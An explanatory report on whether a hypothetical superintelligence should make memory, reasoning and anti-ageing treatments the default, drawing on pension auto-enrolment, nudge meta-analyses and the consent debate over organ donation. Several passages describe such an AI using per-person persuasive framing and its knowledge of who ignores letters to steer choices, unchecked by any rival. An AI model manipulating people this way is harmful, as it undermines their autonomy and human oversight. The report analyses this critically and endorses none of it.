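# Defaults set by a superintelligence for human enhancement and life extension

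## What would it mean for an AI to make enhancement the default?

An enhancement default is an arrangement under which people receive treatments that improve their memory or reasoning, or halt their ageing, unless they decline. Both the treatments and the AI that would provide them are hypothetical, but employers already use a similar default for savings when they enrol staff in a pension and let them opt out. An AI that made enhancement the default would apply this practice to people's bodies and minds, and it would be far more capable than any employer.

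### Defaults, nudges and a pension

Employers in Britain must enrol in a workplace pension any employee who is at least 22, is below state pension age and earns £10,000 a year or more, according to Acas, the public employment advice service. Part of each month's pay then goes into the pension and the employer contributes too, without the employee having to ask. Anyone who would rather keep the money signs an opt-out form. The employer must explain in writing how to leave and may not encourage anyone to do so, according to *Workplace pensions*, the government's guide for employees.

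The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied most of the vocabulary for such schemes. Their book *Nudge* (2008) defines a default as the option that "will obtain if the chooser does nothing". The British scheme is opt-out, because an employee who does nothing becomes a member. Under an opt-in scheme, employees have to fill in a form to join. They have the same two options either way, yet many more new employees save under opt-out.

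A choice architect is anyone who organises the setting in which other people decide, such as an employer, a legislator or a doctor describing treatments. That setting, called the choice architecture, includes the default and the order and wording of the options. A nudge is any feature of it that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing what the options cost. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a school nudges students when it puts fruit at eye level in the cafeteria, but not when it bans junk food there.

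Sunstein and Thaler use the term "libertarian paternalism" for nudging people towards what is good for them. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they call the approach libertarian because people are free to opt out, and paternalistic because they argue that institutions may try to influence people's behaviour even when no third party is affected. Their 2008 book, *Nudge*, gives the aim as making lives "longer, healthier, and better", which fits an ageing treatment better than a pension. But they do not favour every default that others defend in their name. They oppose presumed consent for organ donation, under which a person who has said nothing counts as a donor, and in the final edition of *Nudge* (2021) they complain that readers credited them with supporting it.

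Thaler and Sunstein changed their test for whether people are "better off", which matters a good deal for enhancement. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, wanted to measure this as objectively as possible and warned that people's choices do not always serve their welfare. Five years later, they asked whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". The difference seldom shows with a pension, since nearly everyone wants some money in old age, but it would be obvious with a treatment that adds a century to life. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, separates means paternalism, which helps people reach goals they already have, from ends paternalism, which overrules those goals. His example of an ends paternalist is someone who steers people towards longevity even though they accept certain risks for reasons they think good. He concedes that the line between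 the two often blurs.

### Enhancement and its border with therapy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) reserves the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Steroids that restore normal breathing to someone with an allergy are therapy. Whether a technology counts as enhancement depends on how it is used. An operation to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge.

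Philosophers and doctors have tried to separate treatment from enhancement in several ways, but none has worked. One is to define treatment as whatever the medical profession's accepted standards of care endorse. However, doctors disagree about what medicine is for, and they have long classified new problems as medical. Another is to count as treatment whatever restores a patient to the normal level of functioning for people of similar age and the same sex. But vaccines can raise the body's resistance above the normal range, and hardly anyone thinks doctors should therefore stop giving them. A third approach, which solves some of these problems, is to require a diagnosis. By that test, growth hormone is treatment for a patient with a hormone deficiency and enhancement for a patient whose levels are normal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new diagnoses are not hard to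 invent.

Whether life extension counts as enhancement depends on the test used. If health is judged against a person's age group, a ninety-year-old who is no frailer than her peers is healthy, so halting her ageing would be an enhancement. Under the diagnostic test, the answer depends on whether doctors classify ageing as a disease, and one revision of a diagnostic manual could turn the same treatment into ordinary medicine. The label therefore should not decide whether a default is legitimate. The distinction still has some use in judging what people would want. An unconscious person with a broken leg almost certainly wants it mended, but we can't presume the same about a better memory for someone who has said nothing about wanting one.

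### A well-meaning superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including predicting and persuading people. From here on, this report assumes that the AI means well, is competent and can deliver the treatments safely. This assumption is deliberately generous, because people could object to a hostile AI or to treatments that maimed people without any theory of defaults. The interesting objections are those that would still hold if the AI were well-meaning and competent and its treatments were safe.

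Even under this assumption, a treatment can be safe, in that it works without making people ill, and still not suit everyone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, faster reflexes might help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot into errors. A well-meaning AI would also still have to decide whether to judge a person's life by that person's own standards or by some more objective measure. Thaler and Sunstein's two definitions differ on this point.

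### Four arrangements

With a treatment ready, the AI could arrange the choice in any of four ways. In order of rising pressure they are:

1. Offer on request. The AI makes the treatment known and gives it to those who ask. This is opt-in.
2. Active choice. The AI asks each person and preselects nothing. If people may not decline to answer, this becomes mandated choice.
3. Default with opt-out. The AI treats everyone who has not refused.
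4. Compulsion. The AI treats everyone, or penalises those who refuse.

The order adapts a ladder used in public health ethics. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, ranks public measures from providing information up to direct coercion. Changing the default is one rung above enabling people to choose. The council's *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* gives the example of a restaurant that serves a healthier side dish as standard and offers chips to customers who ask. Active choice has no rung of its own, but it belongs between enabling choice and changing the default, partly because it presses a decision on people who would rather not make one. Some evidence from pension plans also supports this placement. In research cited by Thaler and Sunstein (2003), requiring an answer produced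 more enrolment than opt-in did, but less than automatic enrolment.

The difference between a default and compulsion is smaller than it looks in the list. Sunstein and Thaler describe a continuum based on how much a policy burdens people who choose differently. A seat-belt law with a large fine is coercive, but it becomes less so as the expected fine approaches zero. Similarly, a default moves well toward compulsion if opting out takes a month of appointments.

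More pressure also does not necessarily mean more damage to autonomy. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the Nuffield ladder for assuming that people are most autonomous when others leave them alone, and proposes a two-sided version in which an intervention can add to autonomy. Enhancement could plausibly do so, since a person who reasons better can presumably run her own life better. But that benefit comes from having the enhancement, and the four arrangements differ only in how she comes to have it.

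### Three test cases

How much the choice of arrangement matters depends on the treatment, and three imaginary treatments bring out the differences. The yearly tablet improves memory for twelve months and then wears off. The permanent edit is a single biological change that improves reasoning for life, and no one can reverse it. The ageing treatment holds the body at the age it has reached for as long as the person continues with it, and makes nobody younger. Suppose that each comes with a routine visit to a clinic, where the staff treat anyone who has not refused. (A pension needs no such visit, because payroll can enrol people who never turn up anywhere.)

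| Treatment | Silence under opt-in | Silence under opt-out | What a person can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tablet | Memory stays as it is | A dose every year | The effect lapses within a year of the last dose |
| Permanent edit | Reasoning stays as it is, and the edit remains available | One edit, for life | Nothing |
| Ageing treatment | Ageing continues | Ageing halts at the age when treatment begins | Stopping restarts ageing, but ageing that took place before treatment is permanent |

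Enrolment in the British pension is only partly reversible. According to Acas, an employee who opts out within a month gets back whatever she has paid in. After that she can still stop her contributions, but she may have to wait until retirement for the money. The tablet is about as reversible. Someone who notices late that she is taking it has had at most one unwanted year of its effects per dose, though she can't undo what she did with the better memory. A person can opt out of the edit only before the visit to the clinic, so someone who reads the letter a day late can't opt out at all.

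Refusals can lapse too. Every three years, British employers must re-enrol eligible employees who have opted out of a workplace pension, and those employees have to opt out again if they still don't want it. For a pension this is a small nuisance, and it helps people whose circumstances have changed. If the same rule applied to the permanent edit, a person who had already refused would be changed permanently if she missed a single letter.

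An opt-in default for the ageing treatment has irreversible effects of its own. Someone who doesn't respond to the offer of the edit loses only the benefit she would have had in the meantime, because she can still accept later. A man who ignores the ageing treatment from forty to sixty can also accept it later, but he will then stay biologically sixty. If he never gets round to accepting it, he grows old and dies. Leaving people as they are when in doubt is therefore a much more obvious policy for the edit than for the ageing treatment.

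### How the architect differs from a pension office

Thaler and Sunstein imagine an employee called Janet, who paid a thousand dollars into her retirement plan last year and has forgotten to log on and choose again. They would set the default by asking "what reflective employees in Janet's position would actually want". A personnel department can only estimate this for people like Janet, but a superintelligence might be able to work out what Janet herself would want. Sunstein once imagined something similar, which he called "a little science fiction": a government with direct access to all of people's concerns, which gave them accurate information about everything they cared about. He thought such a government would not be acting paternalistically at all. That may be right about providing information, but an AI that can predict what Janet would want on reflection can also predict which letters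 she will leave unopened, so it would know in advance who will end up with the default because they failed to respond.

A superintelligence could also be more persuasive than a pension office, which sends everyone much the same letter. Even crude changes of wording affect people's choices. Sunstein and Thaler report that patients agree to an operation far more readily when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. A superintelligence could find the wording that works best on each person without writing a false sentence. Almost everyone might then accept the default, even if the opt-out form were one line long and free.

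An employer sets the defaults for a pension and perhaps for health insurance, but an AI that runs the clinics might also arrange schooling, work and credit. Defaults in one of these areas can then make defaults in another harder to refuse. If the AI designs school courses on the assumption that pupils take the memory tablet, refusing the tablet becomes harder, even though the tablet's own opt-out hasn't changed.

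Employees who dislike a firm's arrangements can also look for another firm. Sunstein and Thaler put some weight on this pressure, noting that a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible-tasting food will not do well against competitors. But Sunstein accepts that competition sometimes rewards companies for exploiting their customers' mistakes. Governments face less competition, or none, which leaves the opt-out as the remaining check. Thaler and Sunstein call freedom to choose "the best safeguard against bad choice architecture". A superintelligence without a rival would be in the government's position, except that no opposition party or rival expert could match its understanding of what it was doing. People would have to rely on an opt-out designed by the AI itself.

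## How strongly do defaults change what people do, and why?

Defaults strongly affect what people sign up for. In experiments that compare opt-out with opt-in, making an option the default raises the share of people who end up with it by about 27 percentage points on average, though some defaults have no effect and a few reduce uptake. The effect on later outcomes, such as how much money people have saved, can be much smaller. An AI that made enhancement the default would therefore probably change how many people received it, even if opting out were free, but nobody could estimate the size of that change from a pension scheme.

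### Pension plans and donor registers

The best-known study of a savings default, by Madrian and Shea (2001), looked at an American workplace retirement plan. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that employees were 50 percent more likely to take part when the employer enrolled them automatically than when they had to join themselves. Summarising this and later research in *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) write that automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who contribute but only modestly increases the average contribution.

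Employers can also make auto-escalation the default, so that an employee's contribution rises on a fixed date, usually each year, unless she objects. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler (2013) reported that about 25 percent of employees used auto-escalation when they had to ask for it, and about 85 percent when it was the default.

The other famous case is organ donation. Donor forms can differ by a single word, with people ticking a box either if they want to be a donor or if they don't. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found that the share of people signed up as donors was in the high nineties in opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in countries. Jachimowicz and colleagues think the result influenced governments, and list Argentina, Uruguay, Chile and Wales among the places that later moved to opt-out.

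The donor figures need more careful interpretation than the pension figures. Countries differ in many ways besides their donor forms, and nobody randomly assigned them to opt-in or opt-out systems. Opt-out countries also count anyone who has said nothing as a donor, so a figure in the high nineties mostly shows that few people objected, which may not mean that the rest consented.

### Experiments on defaults alone

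Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from studies that directly compared opt-out and opt-in conditions for choices about shopping, the environment and health. To put the results on one scale, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average effect was 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The figure of 27 percentage points comes from the 38 datasets in which people made a yes-or-no choice.

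This effect is large for a change that leaves every option in place. For comparison, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found effects of 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges and 0.32 for telling households how much energy their neighbours use.

Results varied widely around the average. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the opt-out default significantly reduced uptake. Sampling error accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation between results. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and probably worse for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold weaker preferences about products than about the environment. The paper offers this explanation only as speculation, and most of the variation remained after adjusting for all the study features it coded.

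If strength of preference matters, defaults should affect uptake of the three imaginary treatments by different amounts, though nobody can test this yet. Many people might have no firm view about the yearly tablet and would follow the default. More people would probably have a settled opinion about the permanent edit.

Publication bias can inflate averages like this one, because journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, and their test suggested that eight datasets with *larger* effects were missing. Adding estimates for these raised the average to 0.80. They warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Still, the pattern is plausible, because researchers may not bother to publish another demonstration of something everyone already believes.

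### Why an average over all nudges says little about defaults

The evidence on nudges in general, which is often cited in arguments about defaults, is much more contested. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from defaults, reminders, labels, menu changes and other techniques, and found an average Cohen's d of 0.43. In 2022 the journal that published the study printed several letters disputing that figure.

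The most widely quoted letter is *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022). They fitted many statistical models of how studies might have gone unpublished, and gave the most weight to the models that best predicted the published data. The average effect for all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that supply information, the data favoured an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1.

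Their results for defaults are more favourable than the letter's title suggests. Defaults belong to a group that Mertens and colleagues call "structure" nudges, which change how options are arranged. The corrected estimate for this group was 0.12, with a credible range of 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure rose to 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. This is moderate evidence that structure nudges work, but the group also includes techniques other than defaults.

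Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in a second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. They concluded that some nudges work very well and others not at all, and that researchers barely know which conditions make the difference. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions where large and consistent effects should be expected. They based this on the earlier meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their letter is not independent evidence that defaults work. Calling the effects consistent is also generous, because ten of the 58 results in that meta-analysis showed no clear effect.

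In *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) plotted the individual results instead of correcting the average. In most domains the distribution stopped abruptly at about zero, as if researchers had not published results from nudges that backfired, and a few very large effects gave it a long tail on the positive side. Nearly two-thirds of the effects were smaller than the average.

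*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, reports the results of a later analysis that pooled fourteen meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost exactly zero after a correction for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. Structure nudges again had the highest average, at 0.40, although the difference from other kinds was not statistically reliable. In a *Signal vs. Noise* blog post on the same analysis, Stehlík (2025) concludes that researchers can't yet tell nudges that work from statistical artefacts, partly because most of the underlying meta-analyses were of poor quality.

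| Analysis | All nudges | Structure nudges, including defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Data of Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected, most precise estimates only | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Pool of fourteen meta-analyses, uncorrected | 0.27 | 0.40 |

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 blog post from Replication Index, criticises the corrections for assuming a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread of true effects. Very few published results are negative, so a model that assumes symmetry and places the centre near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired. The published results alone cannot show which account is right.

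That objection is a good one, but the post's alternative figures are less convincing. Replication Index gets average effects of 0.26 and 0.44 by taking only the positive half of the corrected distributions. However, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages about 0.4 simply because the curve is wide, and an architect about to try a nudge does not know which half it will fall in. The post's stronger complaint is that neither letter reported how much variation its own corrected models implied. When Replication Index refitted the models, the standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other, so some nudges could have sizeable effects even if the average is close to zero.

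Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) argue in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* that p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until the result counts as statistically significant, can sometimes make published effects less exaggerated. If journals publish almost nothing except significant results, then without p-hacking the only small studies to appear are those with unusually large estimates. If researchers can push more modest estimates just past the significance threshold, these get published too and bring the average down. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54 percent of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data. They too assume a normal distribution, so Replication Index's objection also applies to their estimate.

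For defaults, though, all these averages have a more basic problem, which is that they combine very different interventions. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up some of the studies behind the figure of 0.43. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served customers bigger portions of pasta and they ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told them that it had involved no nudging. The most negative food result came from people who imagined ordering from a menu that listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two is 1.42, which doesn't help a restaurant decide what to do or an employer make decisions about pensions.

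Maximilian Maier and his co-authors replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that a few extreme studies are a poor guide to how much hundreds of studies differ, and that publication bias distorts estimates of variation as well as averages. These are fair statistical points, but studies of preselected boxes are still the relevant evidence on whether such boxes change behaviour. Those studies show a substantial average effect, and the dispute over reminders and menus gives little reason to revise that estimate.

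Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that a nudge, such as a default, can be highly effective in some conditions and useless or harmful in others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. Effects also tend to be smaller outside academic research. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that the average effect in trials by two government nudge units was 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 in academic journals. Those figures cover many kinds of nudge, not only defaults, but they suggest that a published result may be a poor guide to what happens when a government or an AI applies a nudge to everybody.

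### From enrolment to outcomes

Most of these studies measure what people chose or signed up for. Savings defaults are meant to leave people with more money in old age, and Choi and colleagues tested whether they do.

They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new staff, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the steady saving rate that would have left them with the same amount at the end of the job. The calculation accounts for money people withdrew when they left and employer contributions they forfeited by leaving early.

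Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income. Adding auto-escalation to automatic enrolment raised it by another 0.2 percent. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6 percent, whereas the methods of the early studies would have given 2.6 percent.

Several things reduced the gain. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled often joined later or raised their contributions, which closed much of the gap. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Those who left withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

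People also opted out more than earlier research had suggested. In 21 plans with auto-escalation, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Benartzi and colleagues' figure of 85 percent was much higher partly because, in nearly all their plans, they could count only the people who had opted out before the first increase was due. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was around 60 percent.

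Nine firms are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues say a larger one could give a different result. The American system also makes it unusually easy for people to withdraw their savings when they change jobs. In Britain, opt-out rates did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of income. But each increase also raised the employer contribution that employees would lose by opting out, so this does not show that employees were paying no attention.

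Organ donation has a similar gap between registration and outcome. A registered person becomes a donor only if they die in suitable circumstances and a hospital acts on the registration. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) found no rise in deceased donors in five countries that had switched to opt-out, though a review by Steffel and colleagues is more favourable to the policy. The contrast between low registration rates and rates in the high nineties is therefore a poor guide to how many lives an opt-out law saves.

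How closely enhancement would follow this pattern depends on the treatment. The yearly tablet resembles auto-escalation, because people face the decision again every year and some would drop out each time. With the permanent edit, a person who goes along with the default receives the whole treatment in one visit to the clinic. People who start without the edit could still accept it later, just as employees can catch up on their savings, but nobody who has had it could drop out. An opt-out default for the edit might therefore lose much less of its effect over the years than one for a pension.

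The default's effect on use of the ageing treatment may depend on whether people have to keep taking it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that nudges work better for choices people make once than for behaviour they have to keep up, such as exercising or taking medicine. The pooled nudge results are compatible with this, with an average effect of 0.45 for environmental behaviour and 0.17 for health. However, the health average was not clearly different from zero, and the differences between domains were not statistically reliable. If the ageing treatment were a daily pill, many people who had accepted it by default might soon forget to take it. An AI could avoid this by offering an implant that lasted for years, and the default would then have a much larger effect on how long people lived.

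### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give four explanations for why people stay with a default: changing it takes effort, people don't notice it, they read it as advice, or they compare other options with it and dislike what they would lose. Jachimowicz and colleagues group the first two under ease. But effort and inattention are different problems, since a shorter form helps people who find the paperwork tedious but not those who never open the letter.

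**Effort.** Opting out takes effort, and even a small amount can keep people where they are. Choukhmane (2024) built a model of American workers in which changing a pension contribution costs the equivalent of $250. In the model, that cost, frequent job changes and employer contributions that workers keep only if they stay long enough are together enough to explain why new staff don't enrol themselves and why staff enrolled by their employer don't opt out. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which grouped interventions by mental process, found that changing the effort a choice requires had the largest average effect, at 0.52.

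Jachimowicz and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that defaults worked better when opting out was harder. They doubt that this means much, because few of the studies they analysed had deliberately varied how hard it was. Governments do vary it, as when Chile, which had let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, began to require a notarised statement.

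**Inattention.** Some people never consider the alternatives, because they may not notice that there is a choice or may check only whether the default seems acceptable. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their sample refused so many increases partly because the date of each increase was more noticeable to them than to Vanguard's customers. Inattention can also be temporary. In Oregon's state savings scheme, only 47 percent of previously passive people accepted the first automatic increase. Someone who ignores the first letter about the memory tablet may still refuse the tablet a year later.

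**Perceived endorsement.** People often take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. An employee may assume that her company enrolled her in the pension because it is a good idea. That assumption is sensible if the company knows more about pensions than she does and wants her to do well. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever set them, because these people thought the defaults served aims other than their own.

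To see whether endorsement mattered more widely, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each default was likely to look like advice, from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with a 0.32 larger effect. A default that clearly looked like advice would have an effect about 0.64 larger than one that did not look like advice at all, a difference nearly as large as the average effect. But the ratings are rough, because the coders were guessing what participants had thought and agreed with each other only moderately.

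**Loss aversion.** People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, and a default can determine which outcome they see as a loss. Opting out of a pension feels like giving up income in old age if an employee thinks of the pension as already hers, but joining feels like a pay cut if she thinks of her full salary as hers. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) found that merely labelling a policy as the status quo makes it more attractive. In the meta-analysis, defaults that people were likely to see as the status quo had an effect about 0.31 larger than others, though this result became weaker under a stricter statistical test.

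Loss aversion may work differently for treatments that alter the body. A new employee has no existing pension at the firm to compare with the one on offer, but everyone who receives a letter about the permanent edit already has a mind that works in a certain way, and will probably compare the edit with that, even if the edit is the default. Before the clinic visit, loss aversion might therefore work against the default by making people refuse the edit. With the tablet, it could start to support the default after the first dose, because by the end of the year a person has got used to a better memory and would lose it by stopping.

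### When a superintelligence sets the default

A superintelligence would probably change endorsement more than the other three mechanisms. This is an inference from studies of defaults set by humans, since nobody has tested a default set by an AI far more capable than people.

A pension office's default is weak evidence about what a particular employee should do, because the office knows little about her and may have chosen the default to save on administration. A superintelligence would know more about an ageing treatment than any doctor, and might know more about her than her friends do. If she also believes that it means well, its decision to make the treatment the default could be her best evidence that she should accept it. She might read the whole letter, find the opt-out form easy to fill in, and still keep the default out of trust, in which case a shorter form would not change her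 choice.

The same reasoning predicts the opposite for people who do not trust the AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues' result concerned the architect's intentions, and someone can think an AI is brilliant but doubt that it wants what she wants. She might opt out of a treatment that she would have accepted from her own doctor. A default set by a superintelligence could have an unusually strong effect on some people and a weak or negative effect on others, and a population average would hide both.

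The AI would also be much better at designing defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues think results vary so much partly because human designers do not understand how the details of a default affect the people who face it. A superintelligence could predict those effects and so avoid designs that do nothing or backfire. If it wanted as many people as possible to accept a treatment, it might do much better than the average effect of 27 percentage points, which comes largely from designers who were guessing. It could also use the same knowledge to design a default that influenced people as little as possible.

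## Does the case for savings defaults carry over to changes in the body?

The case for savings defaults carries over only partly to treatments that alter the body. An employer has to pay wages into some account, but a clinic can leave a healthy person alone, and her right over her own body is a reason to do so. That reason is weakest for the ageing treatment, because an untreated person goes on ageing and eventually dies.

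Applied to enhancement, the argument for automatic enrolment has four premises:

1. Some default is unavoidable, because something has to happen to people who make no choice.
2. Most people keep whichever default they start with.
3. An architect should therefore choose the default that serves people best.
4. Enhancement serves people best.

If all this is right, the AI should make enhancement the default.

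### Is leaving people alone just another default?

Sunstein and Thaler use a cafeteria to illustrate why defaults are unavoidable. The manager has to put the food in some order, and any order will affect what customers take, so she may as well pick one that is good for them. Even mandated choice does not remove the problem entirely. Saunders (2023) points out in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* that some people will ignore the order to choose, and the authorities may need a rule for them too.

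The same holds for the tablet, the edit and the ageing treatment, since a person who never replies either receives the treatment or doesn't. But even when there are only two options, they may not be equally acceptable. A neighbour with a spare key must either enter the house or stay out, and the owner's silence doesn't make entering as acceptable as staying out. A choice architect can start by asking which default serves people best only if it is entitled to impose either one on people who have said nothing.

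Medicine generally treats silence as refusal. People have a right not to have their bodies touched or altered, and consent waives that right, so someone who says nothing still has it. If silence counted as permission, patients would have to watch for proposals and refuse the unwanted ones in time. Wrongly withholding a treatment also tends to be easier to correct than wrongly giving one, because the patient can often still ask for it.

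Emergencies are the main exception. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient if waiting would endanger her life or health, unless they know she has refused. They can't ask her, and nearly everyone in her position would want help. With the tablet and the edit, the AI can ask and safely wait for an answer. The ageing treatment comes closer to an emergency because delay does permanent harm. The resemblance is strong for someone who has been in a coma for ten years, but weaker for a healthy man who hasn't opened his post, because the AI could telephone him.

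### Can silence count as consent?

Someone who accepts that treatment needs consent might still argue that people who keep the default have consented. Philosophers have debated this at length for organ donation, using several kinds of consent. The table applies these to a woman who has not answered a letter about the tablet.

| Kind of consent | What the AI would have to claim about her |
|---|---|
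| Tacit | By not objecting, she agreed |
| Presumed | She can be assumed to agree, though nobody has checked |
| Hypothetical | She would agree if someone asked her |
| Normative | She ought to agree, so it doesn't matter that she hasn't |

**Tacit consent** is the only one of these that is actual consent. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members have usually agreed. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that failing to register an objection to donation can also be consent, given suitable background conditions. Den Hartogh (2011), in *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs*, agrees that silence can count as consent by convention or law under certain conditions. Everyone in the meeting has heard the question, knows what silence means and can easily speak up, whereas the woman who never opened her letter hasn't heard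 the question.

Two critics doubt that silence is enough for consent. De Wispelaere (2011), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, objects that Saunders makes consent purely a matter of what people do or don't do, whether or not they approve. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, argues that opt-out registers do not secure actual consent and so do not respect autonomy, though he allows that other considerations may outweigh this failure.

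Saunders replied in 2023 that critics of opt-out tend to compare mandated choice with a public education campaign to opt-out without one. If the authorities sent everyone the same form under both systems, people who objected would have to do exactly the same thing in each. Express consent can also be uninformed, as when people tick boxes about website cookies without reading anything. These are good points, but a returned form at least shows that someone noticed it, whereas silence might mean that the person agrees or that the letter never arrived.

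Even if Saunders is right about organs, his argument does not extend easily to living people. He answers the objection that opt-out violates bodily integrity by saying that "noninterference is not an option", because somebody has to do something with a corpse. That reason does not apply to a healthy woman's memory, which can be left alone.

Presumed and hypothetical consent depend on predicting what a person would agree to. Saunders imagines a country where 99 percent of people have registered as organ donors, and a surgeon who removes a dead patient's organs without checking the register. The patient was very likely registered, but the surgeon has still acted irresponsibly. A superintelligence could make a far better guess about a particular person. But if it can reach her to treat her, it can usually ask her first, and the more confident it is that she will say yes, the less it risks by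 asking.

The best reply is that many willing people never get round to answering. Manson's *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* reports that only 25 percent of people had registered as donors under Britain's opt-in system at the time, while a government taskforce put support for donation at between 65 and 90 percent. Inertia surely explains some of that gap, but Manson warns that people easily favour something in a survey when their answer commits them to nothing.

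**Normative consent** requires no predictions. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells uninjured passengers what to do to save the others. A passenger who refuses her authority must still help, because he ought to have accepted it. Saunders (2010) applies this idea to organs in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*. Donation burdens the dead little and can save lives, so if withholding consent is wrong, the lack of consent may make no moral difference. Saunders would still let people opt out, even for bad reasons.

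Potts, Verheijde and colleagues deny in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* that people have such a duty, and say that Saunders's reasoning leads to "mandatory consent". Manson's objection is more precise. It may be wrong for a rich man to keep things he hardly uses from a poor neighbour, but the neighbour still may not take them. To get from "she ought to agree" to "doctors may go ahead", Saunders has to replace the rule that doctors need consent with a rule that they may act until someone refuses. Manson thinks that rule may have some merit for organs, but says it is misleading to call it consent.

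An enhancement default follows the same rule, so its defenders would have to justify that rule directly. They have weaker grounds for doing so than Saunders did. The tablet chiefly benefits the person who takes it, and she presumably has no duty to others to improve her memory. The edit might help others if cleverer people made useful discoveries, but the person who has the edit is alive and will experience its effects.

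### What staying with a default reveals

If only a few percent of people opted out, the AI should not take this as proof that nearly everyone approved, because people also stay with defaults they dislike. Suppose a person would pay up to L to be rid of the default, and she thinks opting out would cost her C. She will leave only if L is greater than C. If she stays, an observer learns only that her loss from the default is no larger than the apparent cost of leaving, and she may have no loss.

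For example, suppose 1,000 people receive letters about the tablet, and filling in a form to refuse or request it feels to each of them like paying $250.

| People | Value of a year's tablet to each | Under opt-out | Under opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $400 | Take it | Request it |
| 250 | $100 | Take it | Go without |
| 450 | -$100 | Take it | Go without |
| 100 | -$400 | Refuse it | Go without |

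Under opt-out, 90 percent of people take the tablet, even though 55 percent would rather not. Under opt-in, 80 percent don't take it. A choice architect who treated staying with the default as approval could claim strong public support for either default.

Which default serves people best depends on why they avoid the form. If the form really takes $250 worth of time and trouble, the total benefit is $35,000 under opt-out and $30,000 under opt-in. If it takes a minute and people merely dread it, so that the $250 affects their behaviour but not their welfare, the total is $60,000 under opt-out and $80,000 under opt-in. Everyone behaves identically in both cases, so behaviour alone can't show which default is better. Economists face the same difficulty with pensions. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) therefore assessed defaults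 under several explanations of why workers stay with them.

A default can also change what people want. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with cheaper but less reliable service. Asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of each group picked the one they already had, and fewer than 6 percent picked the other group's. Picking a different option in the survey required no paperwork, so the effort of switching can't easily explain the result.

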